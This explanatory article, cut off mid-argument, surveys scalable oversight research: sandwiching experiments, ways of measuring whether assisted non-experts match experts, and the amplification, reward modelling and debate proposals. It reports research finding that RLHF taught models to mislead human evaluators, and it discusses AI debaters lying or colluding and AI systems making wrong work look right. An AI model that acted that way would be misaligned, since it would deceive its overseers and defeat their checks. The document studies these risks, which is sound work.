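# Can non-experts with AI tools match unassisted experts? The weak-labeller question in scalable oversight

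## What is being asked and how a match is measured

Scalable oversight, which some researchers call amplified oversight, refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. These methods are needed because developers rely on human judgment to train and check AI systems. Many tasks cannot be scored automatically, such as writing a fair summary or giving sound medical advice. Developers therefore show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better, train a second model (the reward model) on those choices, and adjust the AI system until its outputs score well with the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers also rely on people to check the finished system by reading its outputs and marking the bad ones.

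All of this works only as well as the readers can judge. Training strengthens whatever they approve of. If a reader cannot find the mistake in a fluent, confident answer, that answer earns the same reward as a correct one, and over many rounds the system gets better at producing answers that only look correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this effect on models of that time. RLHF raised people's approval of the outputs without necessarily making the outputs more correct. People checking answers to questions misjudged them 42.9% of the time before the training and 58.5% after it, which is worse than chance. For computer programs, the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. When the researchers trained with a more faithful reward, wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

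A weak labeller is a supervisor whose unaided judgements on a task are worse than an expert's. The question is whether a weak labeller, here a person without expertise, can use an AI tool that structures the work to judge or produce work as well and as fast as a specialist doing the same task without the tool. If so, there is some reason to hope that experts with good tools could supervise systems that outperform every expert, because those experts would be in the position the non-expert is in today. If not, the number of specialists limits oversight now, and it is unclear who could supervise systems that surpass the best of them.

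*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, defines three roles that recur in research on this question. The non-expert understands the task and means well but lacks some crucial skill or knowledge. The AI model has most or all of the needed skill, but people can't rely on it to use that skill properly. The expert can judge the work and makes a good-faith effort to do so. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) apply the same roles to people who describe a website in plain language and leave the programming to an AI. They add that the weakness can lie in the situation as well as in the person. Even a knowledgeable user may lack the time to spell out what they want or to check a long output, and by this definition that user is also a weak labeller.

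### The sandwiching proposal

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the experiment that most of this research builds on in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But when asked about an illness, it tended to continue the text as some random internet user might. The people who wanted the advice were badly placed to fix this, because the model in some sense understood more about illness than they did, so they could not easily tell whether they were getting its best advice.

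Cotra wanted tasks of this kind, which she called "fuzzy", because training on them has to rely on human judgement. She contrasted them with Go. The program AlphaGo Zero probably plays moves that top players could not recognise as good, but the rules settle who won, so training on wins and losses still brings out the program's full strength. Health advice has no such signal, so a person has to judge which answer was better, and the limits of that person's judgement affect the training.

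The experiment "sandwiches" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. The more capable group trains a version of the model with its own demonstrations and feedback, and the less capable group tries to match that version's performance by some other process. Cotra suggested having people who cannot code train a model to write short functions, people who know very little physics or economics train one to answer long questions in those fields, and people who barely know French (or have only a dictionary) train one to translate it. She guessed that success would take several aids together: models that explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers, ways of splitting a problem among many people, explanations in terms the overseer already understands, and better methods for training workers and separating their good judgements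 from their mistakes.

The non-experts may not get any help from experts during the attempt. In Bowman and colleagues' version, the rule also covers written material that experts produced beforehand, so a group working on medical advice could not consult the medical literature. The experts grade the results at the end of each cycle. The rule is this strict because the experiment simulates supervising a system that is better than every expert, when the supervisors will have nobody to ask. In the experiment, however, experts can find the non-experts' mistakes before those mistakes do any harm.

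Bowman and colleagues describe the work as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying until they are convinced that the model performs well. The experts then check whether they are right, and in the outer loop the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that gets the inner loop right on the first attempt, across many tasks, without outside correction. This is harder than achieving a good average score, because the non-experts must also know when they have succeeded.

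Researchers later worked out what a sandwiching project needs before it can start:

- It needs a trustworthy measure of success, such as the verdict of people who have the full information or the relevant training.
- It needs a model that can outperform the people who supervise it. Researchers can arrange this by choosing people who lack the expertise, or artificially, by giving capable people too little time or letting them see only snippets of a long document. The artificial version is easier to run but strains the comparison with future systems.
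- Simple methods must leave room for improvement, and the shortfall should come mainly from poor supervision. If a larger model would fix the problem, the experiment says little about oversight.
- Finally, it needs some plausible plan for beating the simple methods.

One commenter on Cotra's post welcomed it overall but objected to judging the success of such projects entirely by human feedback, because people may not understand a problem well enough even to ask the right questions.

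### Five groups to compare

A full test compares five groups on the same items: non-experts alone, the AI alone, non-experts with the AI, experts alone, and experts with the AI. Suppose they score 50, 75, 74, 80 and 86 out of 100, respectively.

The group under test is the assisted non-experts, who scored 74. That score doesn't show that the tool helped unless it is compared with the unaided non-experts' 50, because the questions might have been easy or the participants might have known more than the researchers thought. Bowman and colleagues found from their unaided condition that two of their ten recruits, working alone, did better than the model, and they left those two out of the results.

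The AI's own score is the easiest to forget, and here it changes the conclusion. The assisted non-experts come within six points of the experts, but the AI alone would have scored 75, one point more than they did with its help. This problem grows as models improve. In the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human judges in scalable oversight, the aids that researchers gave judges produced no overall advantage. The paper notes that it is hard for a human and a model together to beat a model that is already highly accurate.

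A study that leaves out unassisted experts has no standard of its own for judging a match. Researchers sometimes borrow an expert score from earlier work, as Bowman and colleagues did in the first sandwiching experiment. One of their two expert scores was a guess at how a committee of experts would do, and the other came from a team working without the participants' time limit. A borrowed score can show roughly how far non-experts are from expert performance, but it can't show that they do equally good work, and it usually can't be used to compare speed.

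The fifth group is experts with the AI. The question compares the assisted non-expert with an unassisted expert, which is the right test of whether a tool can replace training. An employer choosing who should do the checking would compare the two when both have the tool, because the expert can use it too. In the invented scores, the assisted expert leads the assisted non-expert by 12 points (86 against 74), twice the unassisted expert's lead of 6. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many capability thresholds in policy refer to expert-level work without specifying whether the human baseline has AI help. Cotra suggested that once a model beats every unaided expert, researchers could give both ordinary people and experts the best available aids and see whether the two groups end up training similar models. If the aids work, individual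 expertise should no longer matter much.

The comparison also depends on keeping the groups separate. Researchers should assign non-experts at random to work with or without the tool, and do the same with experts. They cannot assign expertise at random, so comparisons between experts and non-experts always carry more doubt. *Principles and Guidelines* lists ways AI trials in particular go wrong even after proper randomisation. For example, the developer may update the model halfway through the study, or participants in the control group may secretly use a chatbot. If "unaided" non-experts do this, their score rises and the tool under test looks less useful than it is.

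### Gap closed, errors caught and time

The simplest summary of the result is the gap closed, the share of the distance between unaided non-experts and experts that assistance removes:

gap closed = (assisted non-experts − unaided non-experts) / (experts − unaided non-experts)

If non-experts score 50 alone and 74 with the tool, and unassisted experts score 80, the tool closes 24 of the 30 points separating the two groups, or 80%. The percentage is negative if the tool lowers the non-experts' scores, and above 100% if they outscore the experts.

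The measure allows comparisons between tasks with different scales, but it does not show the size of the remaining gap or the original one. Experts who score 80% make 20 errors per hundred items, while the assisted group, at 74%, makes 26. The assisted group has closed 80% of its gap but still makes 30% more errors than the experts. If unaided non-experts score 78% and experts 80%, a rise to 79.6% also closes 80% of the gap, but a few lucky guesses could produce that rise. Reports of the gap closed should therefore include the raw scores.

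For oversight there is a deeper trouble with any overall score, which is that a person can earn a good one by agreeing with a good AI. The error-catch rate looks only at the items the AI gets wrong and gives the share on which the person's final answer is right. Its counterpart is the share of right final answers on the items the AI gets right. Take 100 items, an AI that is right on 75 of them, and two people who both score 74:

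| | Right where the AI is right (75 items) | Right where the AI is wrong (25 items) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 69 (92%) | 5 (20%) | 74 |
| Second person | 60 (80%) | 14 (56%) | 74 |

The two people are equally accurate, but the second catches more than half of the AI's errors, while the first catches a fifth. If the AI's errors are dangerous, the second is a much better overseer, although she also discards 15 good answers.

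The two rates also show when a person improves on the AI's own accuracy. The person must catch more errors than they spoil right answers, which gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is 75% accurate, a person who spoils 2% of its right answers must catch more than 6% of its errors to improve on its accuracy. If it is 95% accurate, the same person must catch more than 38%, because the AI gives nineteen right answers for every error.

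Studies of real people find that the two rates can change separately. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) includes an experiment in which non-experts, recruited online, inspected electronic products for faults with an AI's help. Some saw only the AI's quality score, and others also saw an explanation. Those who saw the explanation overruled more of the AI's wrong predictions (79.1% against 65.8%), but the groups differed much less in the share of accurate predictions they followed (95.2% against 92.9%). Both groups caught a high share of the AI's errors, probably partly because they could compare each product with a picture of a faultless one, which isn't possible in many tasks that matter for oversight.

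In research on human reliance on AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They found 22 studies that measured over-reliance and under-reliance objectively, but no agreement on how to do it. All but two of the studies used novices as participants, so this literature provides little evidence about experts. Other common measures, how often a person agrees with the AI or switches to its answer, are less useful here because they do not show whether doing so was sensible. For that reason, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats reliance on good outputs and reliance on bad ones as separate components.

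*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies a widely used scheme in which each person answers alone, then answers again after seeing the AI's advice. The scheme sorts the results into four outcomes. If the person was right and the AI wrong, the person either keeps their answer or switches to the AI's. If the person was wrong and the AI right, the person either accepts the advice or rejects it. Recording the first answer lets researchers see what the advice changed, which they cannot learn from the error-catch rate. But the four outcomes omit items that the person at first and the AI both got wrong. The error-catch rate includes these items, which may account for most of the AI's errors when a non-expert works on a hard task.

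The last measure is time per item, which should include all the time the person spends using the tool, such as writing prompts, reading replies and checking sources. The fastest way to use an AI is to defer to it, accepting its answer without an independent check. A person who defers on every item will match the AI's accuracy in seconds but catch none of its errors. A large time saving is therefore little evidence about oversight unless the study also reports the error-catch rate.

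### What counts as a match

A non-significant difference between assisted non-experts and experts does not show that the two groups match. As Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, weak statistical power can also produce a non-significant result. Suppose that assisted non-experts get 70 of 100 items right and experts get 80 of another 100. A standard significance test finds no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from the non-experts being about 22 points worse to 2 points better. The study is too small to distinguish near-equality from a very large deficit. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence, of which 67% claimed it from a non-significant test and only 23% used a suitable test with a limit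 fixed beforehand.

The suitable test here is a non-inferiority test, which aims to show that a new treatment is "not unacceptably worse" than the old one (Schumi and Wittes, 2011, *Through the looking glass*). Before the study, the researchers fix a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. The test assumes that the assisted non-experts fall short of the experts by at least that margin, and rejects this assumption only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes every shortfall of that size or larger. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from 3 points worse to 2 points better passes. An interval from 8 worse to 4 better fails, though it would also count as "no significant difference". An interval from 4 worse to 1 worse passes even though it shows that the non-experts are worse, because the whole interval is within the margin.

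The result therefore depends heavily on the margin. Axelsson suggests asking how much worse the new option could be and still be acceptable, given its other benefits, such as lower cost. He also describes a common safeguard in drug trials, which is to set the margin at no more than half of a cautious estimate of the established treatment's advantage over a placebo. Here, the unaided non-expert corresponds to the placebo. If experts lead unaided non-experts by 30 points, as in the invented example, the margin could be at most 15 points under this rule, and a group could "match" the experts by closing only half of the gap. That seems too generous for safety work. With a 10-point margin, the group would have to close at least 67% of the gap, and with a 5-point margin, at least 83%.

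Careless work can make it easier to find a match, because it tends to hide real differences that an ordinary trial would be trying to detect. Schumi and Wittes give the extreme case of a botched trial in which both groups receive the same mixture of treatments, so the new treatment appears non-inferior. Bored experts would produce a similarly misleading match in an oversight study, as would questions that everybody can answer or experts who secretly take their answers from the same chatbot. The best protection is to include a group of unaided non-experts. If the experts do not clearly beat them on the same items, the study could not have detected a lack of expertise in the assisted group either. The choice of experts also matters, since assisted non-experts who match graduate students may still fall well short of specialists, even if the graduate students nearly match the specialists.

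The required numbers are larger than many people expect. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* prints a usual formula for two groups of equal size, which in simplified notation is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (d + m)²

Here n is the number of judgements in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the expected accuracies, d is the expected difference (negative if the non-experts are worse) and m is the margin. The z values reflect how much error the researchers will tolerate. For a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a match, z₁ is 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting a true match, z₂ is 0.842. If both groups are truly 80% accurate, the top of the fraction is 6.18 × 0.32, or about 1.98. Dividing by 0.05² gives about 790 judgements per group for a 5-point margin, and dividing by 0.10² gives about 200 for a 10-point margin, so halving the margin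 quadruples the number needed. Fewer judgements are needed when accuracy is higher. The manual for *artbin*, a program for such calculations, gives 457 per group when both groups are 90% accurate and the margin is 5 points.

These figures assume that the two groups are exactly equal. If the assisted non-experts truly score 74% against the experts' 80%, the 10-point margin requires about 1,360 judgements per group, and they should fail under the 5-point margin because they are 6 points behind. A stricter error limit also increases the number of judgements needed. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims, and using 0.5% instead of 5% here raises the 790 judgements per group to about 1,500. To claim that non-experts are as good and as fast, a study must also pass a second test, on time, with its own margin.

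The 790 judgements must also be independent, and they are not when one person supplies many of them. Someone who trusts the AI too readily will do so on item after item, so each further answer from her adds less information than an answer from someone new. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the correction, known as the design effect, which multiplies the required sample by 1 + ρ(m − 1). The m is now the number of answers per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no likeness) to 1 (complete likeness). In educational research most values of ρ lie between 0 and 0.20. If ρ is 0.1 and each person gives 40 answers, the factor is 4.9, so each group needs almost 3,900 judgements from about 97 people. Twenty people giving 40 answers each would supply 800 answers, equivalent to about 163 independent ones.

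Asking the same people more questions helps only up to a point, because each person's answers form a cluster, as patients at the same clinic do. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that the more alike the members of a cluster are, the closer the effective sample size comes to the number of clusters, and that confidence intervals that ignore the clustering are too narrow. With four people on a task, the number whose answers Bowman and colleagues counted, and ρ at 0.1, the effective sample size stays below 40 however many questions each person answers. The questions are also a sample, and a different set might have suited the AI better or worse. Radiology studies face the same problem when several doctors read the same scans, so planning tools such as the one in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* calculate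 how many readers and cases a non-inferiority test needs.

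## The case that structured help can bring non-experts to expert level

Researchers who expect assisted non-experts to pass such a test point out that people can often recognise good work they could not do themselves. Someone who could never design a smartphone can compare two in a shop, and football fans can tell which side is playing better, although few of them could play at that level. If the same is true of AI systems' work, judging it takes less skill than doing it, and good tools might supply the skill that a non-expert still lacks.

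### Checking and producing

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that "evaluation is easier than generation". He points out that companies judge their employees' work in far less time than the work took, and that if they couldn't, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random. In his peer-review example, a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it. Yet separate committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

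Agreement between peer review committees is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right. Peer review does show that checking a paper takes less time than producing one, but it doesn't show that checking takes less expertise, because the reviewers are experts too.

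*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) gives a cleaner example from mathematics, the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. A round trip of 20 towns, some of them linked by roads, could visit them in about 60 quadrillion orders. Good algorithms skip most of these, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Yet anyone can check a proposed route with a pencil, by confirming that each road exists and that each town appears exactly once.

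Proponents of the claim acknowledge exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is really yours. Judging a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as working it out, though Leike and his co-authors argue that judging is again the easier task once the person also asks for an explanation. Leike adds in his 2022 essay that work designed to mislead may be much harder to check than honest work. If you can't safely run a program because you suspect it contains hidden malicious code, writing your own might be easier than finding the flaw.

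Checking work can also be easier than producing it and still be too hard for a non-expert. Checking a proof in advanced mathematics is easier than writing it, but someone who has never studied the subject can do neither. The non-expert needs help with the checking. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a person reviewing a large body of code. People are bad at finding bugs, but if an AI system points to the faulty line and supplies an input that makes the program fail, the person only has to confirm that the bug is real, which is much easier. Three proposals published in 2018 set out ways to organise such help.

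### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) begins with a person who faces a question too big to answer alone. The person asks copies of an AI system useful sub-questions, one at a time, and combines the replies into an answer. The AI system then trains on these answers, so it learns to give directly what the person and several copies had to work out in steps. The person then uses copies of the improved system to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

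At first the AI's replies are random and useless, so the person can answer only the simplest questions. Once the AI has learned those answers, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, which the AI then learns too. If all goes well, the final system approximates what an enormous team of copies of that person could do.

Their main example is comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Nobody can take in the whole problem, and waiting to see which system works better would take ten years. So the person asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question splits again into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. The copies supply most of the facts. The person decides how to weigh them, for example how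 much risk is acceptable, and the AI is supposed to learn these value judgements too.

All this assumes that a person coordinating several copies does better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues think this condition is easy to meet. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, that is enough to train on, and the next cycle starts from the improved system. They point out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, which copies trained only to answer the question shouldn't have.

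The experiments covered five small computing tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a fixed program, rather than a person, split up the tasks, and the paper says that the results do not show whether people can split up real tasks.

The research organisation Ought applied the same idea to judging answers in a 2019 talk, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, and called the method factored evaluation. Suppose two experts give you opposite advice about whether to have laser eye surgery, and you can't tell which of them is right. You can still read ten Reddit posts about the surgery and see which of two summaries reflects them better. With a reliable summary of the posts and another of a recent clinical trial, you can judge which of two lists of relevant factors is better. That helps you judge a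 comparison of surgery and glasses on those factors, and then the advice itself.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and their co-authors keep RLHF's reward model but give AI helpers to the people who train it. Developers first train a helper on tasks that people can judge unaided. The helper then helps people judge a second AI system on harder tasks, and the second system, once trained, helps them judge a third.

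Training an AI to write fantasy novels would take far too long if a person had to read a whole novel for every judgement. Instead, AI helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so people can train the helpers without being novelists. Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which each manager judges only the people directly below. If everyone is competent, the company can do things that no single person in it could do or even evaluate.

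The helpers have to cover every aspect of the work, because the new system may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. The helpers' mistakes must also not grow from one stage to the next, and the 2018 paper leaves open whether they would. Leike added in his 2023 talk that after a few stages, people depend on helpers whose work they can't judge directly, and it is hard to know when to trust them.

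He thinks the chain only has to reach far enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, meaning research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. By early 2026, Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, but not because of this method. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks, although his team's scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess is that its techniques added little because the fuzzy tasks for which it has trustworthy answers don't benefit from reasoning.

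### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two AI systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, but the systems choose their own answers, so both may give the same one.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to make the whole story fit the facts, while the opponent needs to find only one part that doesn't. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph and the judge can't. One says it shows a cat, and that a small rectangle in it contains the cat's green eye. The other lies and says it shows a dog on a lawn, and that the green is a blade of grass. But then there should also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar needs another lie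 to explain why there isn't, which gives the opponent something else to attack.

A debate can also be short even when the full argument is very long. Suppose two debaters are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches or the weather. Alice would have used a better objection if she had one, so the judge can infer that her other objections are no stronger. Because the debaters have reason to raise their best points, the judge also doesn't have to think of the right sub-questions, which the person in amplification has to do.

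People already use this method informally. Courts ask juries with no special training to decide between expert witnesses. One listener at Leike's talk described often not really understanding what physicists said about quantum gravity, and learning to get two of them to argue with each other.

### How far two debaters can extend a judge's reach

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. They replace the human judge with a program that can do only a limited amount of work, while the debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge's limit may grow as a polynomial of the question's length n, such as n² or n³, but no faster. When a long question gets one symbol longer, n² barely changes, whereas an exponential such as 2ⁿ doubles.

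Working alone, the judge can settle the problems in a class called P, which are the ones it can solve within its limit.

If one adviser gives the judge a piece of evidence, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, where every true "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check. The round trip through 20 towns is one such problem. The judge could not have found the route but can check it, so the judge doesn't have to trust the adviser. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it.

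Some questions have no short proof that anyone knows of. Suppose the question is whether White, in some board game, has a move that wins whatever Black replies. A judge who is shown White's move would still have to check all of Black's replies. A second adviser who wants Black to win will choose Black's best reply, so the judge has to examine only that one. Logicians would write the question as ∃x ∀y H(x, y), meaning that there is a move x such that, for every reply y, the judge's check H favours White. In a debate, one adviser chooses x and the other chooses y, and every further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula.

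If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially with the question's length, debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof is short because, by a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written as such a chain of choices.

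The paper's example of counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't check a million numbers, but the rules require Alice to state how many of the primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has only had to do some addition and one test. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would never have had a wrong figure to point to.

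The paper calls these results analogies, and they carry over to people only under some strong assumptions. The judge has to decide the last small step correctly, even when the right decision contradicts the judge's beliefs. Irving and colleagues suspect that there is a threshold of judging ability above which debate works, but they don't know whether people reach it. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, or training judges. The judge must also rule against a debater caught in one misleading claim, even if that debater also made a more appealing point. When debaters show the judge part of a document or picture, that part has to be genuine.

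The debaters must be about equally strong, or the stronger one could lie without being exposed. Two copies of the same model would meet this condition. Only one debater can be allowed to win, because if both could win, they would have a reason to collude. They must also play close to perfectly, which training might not achieve. For example, debaters that have become honest might lose the ability to expose lies, which would make lying a winning strategy again.

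Later theory has relaxed the assumption of unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its own computing time is limited. A harder problem is that some misleading arguments have a flaw that even a capable opponent can't find.

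### Following one dispute to the end

Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who has to check a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar field of mathematics. One debater says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729, the other defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference simple enough for the judge to check. Having to name the first mistake stops the critic from moving on to a new complaint whenever the last one fails. Irving and colleagues still expect the example to leave readers uneasy, since the judge may not know what most of the words mean.

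An invented case with a more familiar subject shows the whole process. A building manager with no engineering training receives a 40-page AI-written report about a 10-metre aluminium rail on a roof. The report concludes that a 10-millimetre gap at the end of the rail leaves enough room for it to expand in hot weather. Alice defends the report. Bob says the gap is too small and that the first mistake is in step 31, which gives the rail's expansion as 7.2 millimetres.

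Alice replies that step 31 only applies the usual formula, in which the expansion is the length times the temperature rise times a number that depends on the metal. Bob accepts the formula, the length and the rise of 60 degrees, but objects to the number used for the metal. The report uses 12 millionths per degree, which he says is the figure for steel.

Alice now has few possible replies. If she says the rail is steel, the manager can check the parts list, which shows aluminium. If she says 12 millionths is right for aluminium, the manager can find the correct figure, about 23 millionths, in a table of materials. With that figure the rail grows by 10,000 × 60 × 0.000023 = 13.8 millimetres, which is more than the gap allows. Bob wins, and the manager can reject the 40-page report after checking two facts and doing one multiplication.

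The other methods could lead to the same step. In amplification, the manager might ask one copy of the AI what the rail is made of and another how much that metal expands. In recursive reward modelling, a helper trained to find mistakes in calculations would flag the number.

If the report were right, Bob might dispute a correct step, and the table would then show that he was wrong. But the manager still would not have checked the other steps, and would be approving them because Bob, who had every reason to find a mistake, had not found one. The approval would therefore depend on how good Bob is at finding mistakes, whereas a rejection would rest on facts the manager had seen.

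### What experiments should find

If this view is right, assisted non-experts should do better than both unaided non-experts and the AI alone. The second prediction follows from the assumption behind amplification, that a person working with several copies of the AI does better than one copy. The tool in the earlier invented example would not produce this second result.

The error-catch rate should rise as well, because the help is supposed to expose mistakes. Leike's 2023 talk describes a way to test this. Researchers take a real answer from an AI system and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show each participant only one version, with or without AI help, and check whether the participant finds the flaw. Participants with help should find more flaws without rejecting more sound answers. A listener objected that participants might learn to notice signs of tampering instead of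 real mistakes, and Leike agreed that this could be difficult to rule out.

Debates should favour the truth more strongly as the debaters get better, since the theory concerns near-perfect players. Judges should also settle on an answer as a debate goes on. Irving and colleagues say the method isn't working if each new statement still changes the judges' minds at the end.

Assisted experts should have only a small lead over assisted non-experts. Assisted non-experts should also work quickly, because following one dispute takes much less time than reading everything. The benefit should be largest when a disagreement can be narrowed to something a layperson can look up or test, and it should shrink or disappear when the AI gives only a yes or no without its reasoning.

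## The case that a tool cannot replace expertise

The building manager could settle the dispute over the aluminium rail with a parts list and a table of materials because Bob had already found the mistake. Critics doubt that oversight will usually go so well. They argue that non-experts often don't know what to ask, that non-experts' good scores may only show that they copied the AI, and that some arguments have a flaw nobody can find.

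### Not knowing what to ask

A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra's 2021 post, said that businesses have faced something like the sandwiching problem for centuries. In this comparison, the non-expert is a business owner who needs a contract and has a rough idea of what she wants but knows little about the law. The AI is her lawyer, who knows the law but not what she wants. The expert is an owner who also specialises in contract law, and the commenter expected her to write a much better contract than the other two could together.

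The contract can go wrong even if the owner and the lawyer are both honest and good at their jobs. Suppose the owner's main supplier closes every August. She doesn't mention it because she doesn't realise that the standard delivery clause would put the supplier in breach every summer, and the lawyer doesn't know to ask. An owner with legal training would see the conflict as soon as she read the clause. The commenter had seen the same thing in software, where a designer who could program did far better than one who had to rely on an engineer. These examples are one person's impressions, and none of them involves a tool built to draw out what the non-expert knows.

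In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a more dangerous case. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The design works, and the user publishes it so that everyone can have clean power. The user never thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, though the model would have answered yes. Because the published plans can't be withdrawn, anyone can soon build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

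The error-catch rate would not reflect this failure at all, because the model gave no wrong answers. Any experiment that gives participants a fixed list of questions would also fail to detect it, because the list removes the step they can't do, choosing the questions.

Another critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented on a draft of Cotra's post. He asked how people could use a system that is better than they are at finding inputs that fool people, without being fooled themselves. He thought sandwiching might test this, because researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool gullible people and then have less gullible people check whether they had succeeded. But the check would lose its value if the researchers tried too many times or used too capable a system. He had more hope for methods that look inside the model, since nobody knew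 where GPT-3 stored its medical knowledge or how to make the model use it.

Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, worried that researchers trying to get good medical advice from a model would spend most of their effort on problems specific to medicine. If so, non-experts might reach expert level on one task with a method that fails on the next. Cotra agreed that the methods should be general and said the tasks should serve as case studies, but she didn't think researchers could study alignment without any task.

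The commenter who made the contract comparison gave an 80% chance that solving sandwiching in a way that works across fields would require major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that people had put little effort into the problem so far, and that nobody knew whether it was "pretty easy" or "very hard".

The natural reply is that the tool could supply the missing questions. Wentworth himself describes an aircraft whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots coming in to land kept pulling the wrong one. The fix was a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. The designers of an AI tool could likewise deal with a danger once, instead of relying on every user to think of it. One reader of his post suggested a system that would keep talking to the user until it was clear that the user understood what the fusion plans could do. In a debate, the opponent would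 also have good reason to mention the bomb.

Another commenter answered the contract comparison differently, suggesting that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. That is impractical in real life, but amplification might achieve something similar by putting an enormous number of copies of the owner to work on the contract. Because no copy would study for a year, this works only if the work can be split into questions that each copy can handle quickly.

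A user who asks the right question still has to judge the answer. If the AI answers that the generator can't become a bomb and gives reasons, a user who can't assess those reasons is no safer for having asked. Better questions therefore help only if checking the answers takes much less expertise than producing them.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Wentworth has argued that checking a solution is not, in general, easier than producing one. People who think it is often have in mind problems in NP, such as the round trip through 20 towns, but NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

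His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. A beginner can write one that prints "hello" and ends. Telling whether someone else's program will stop can be far harder, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do it for every program. For example, a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic will stop only if there is one.

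However, a judge doesn't have to decide every case. She can send back the program that searches for contradictions and ask for one that obviously stops. Similarly, you can recognise a tall pile of sand without deciding whether a pile slightly over six inches counts as tall, because you can always ask for a taller one.

This is a good answer when whoever did the work is trying to help. But a judge sends back only the work that looks doubtful to her, and RLHF can teach an AI to make wrong work look right. Wrong code can look right even without any bad intent. If you pay a contractor to write part of an app, you want to know that the code does what you asked and has no security holes. Formal verification tools can prove such things, but first you have to state exactly what you want in the tool's language, which may take as much work as writing the code. A person checking code also has to understand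 whatever techniques it uses, whereas she could stick to ones she knows if she wrote it herself.

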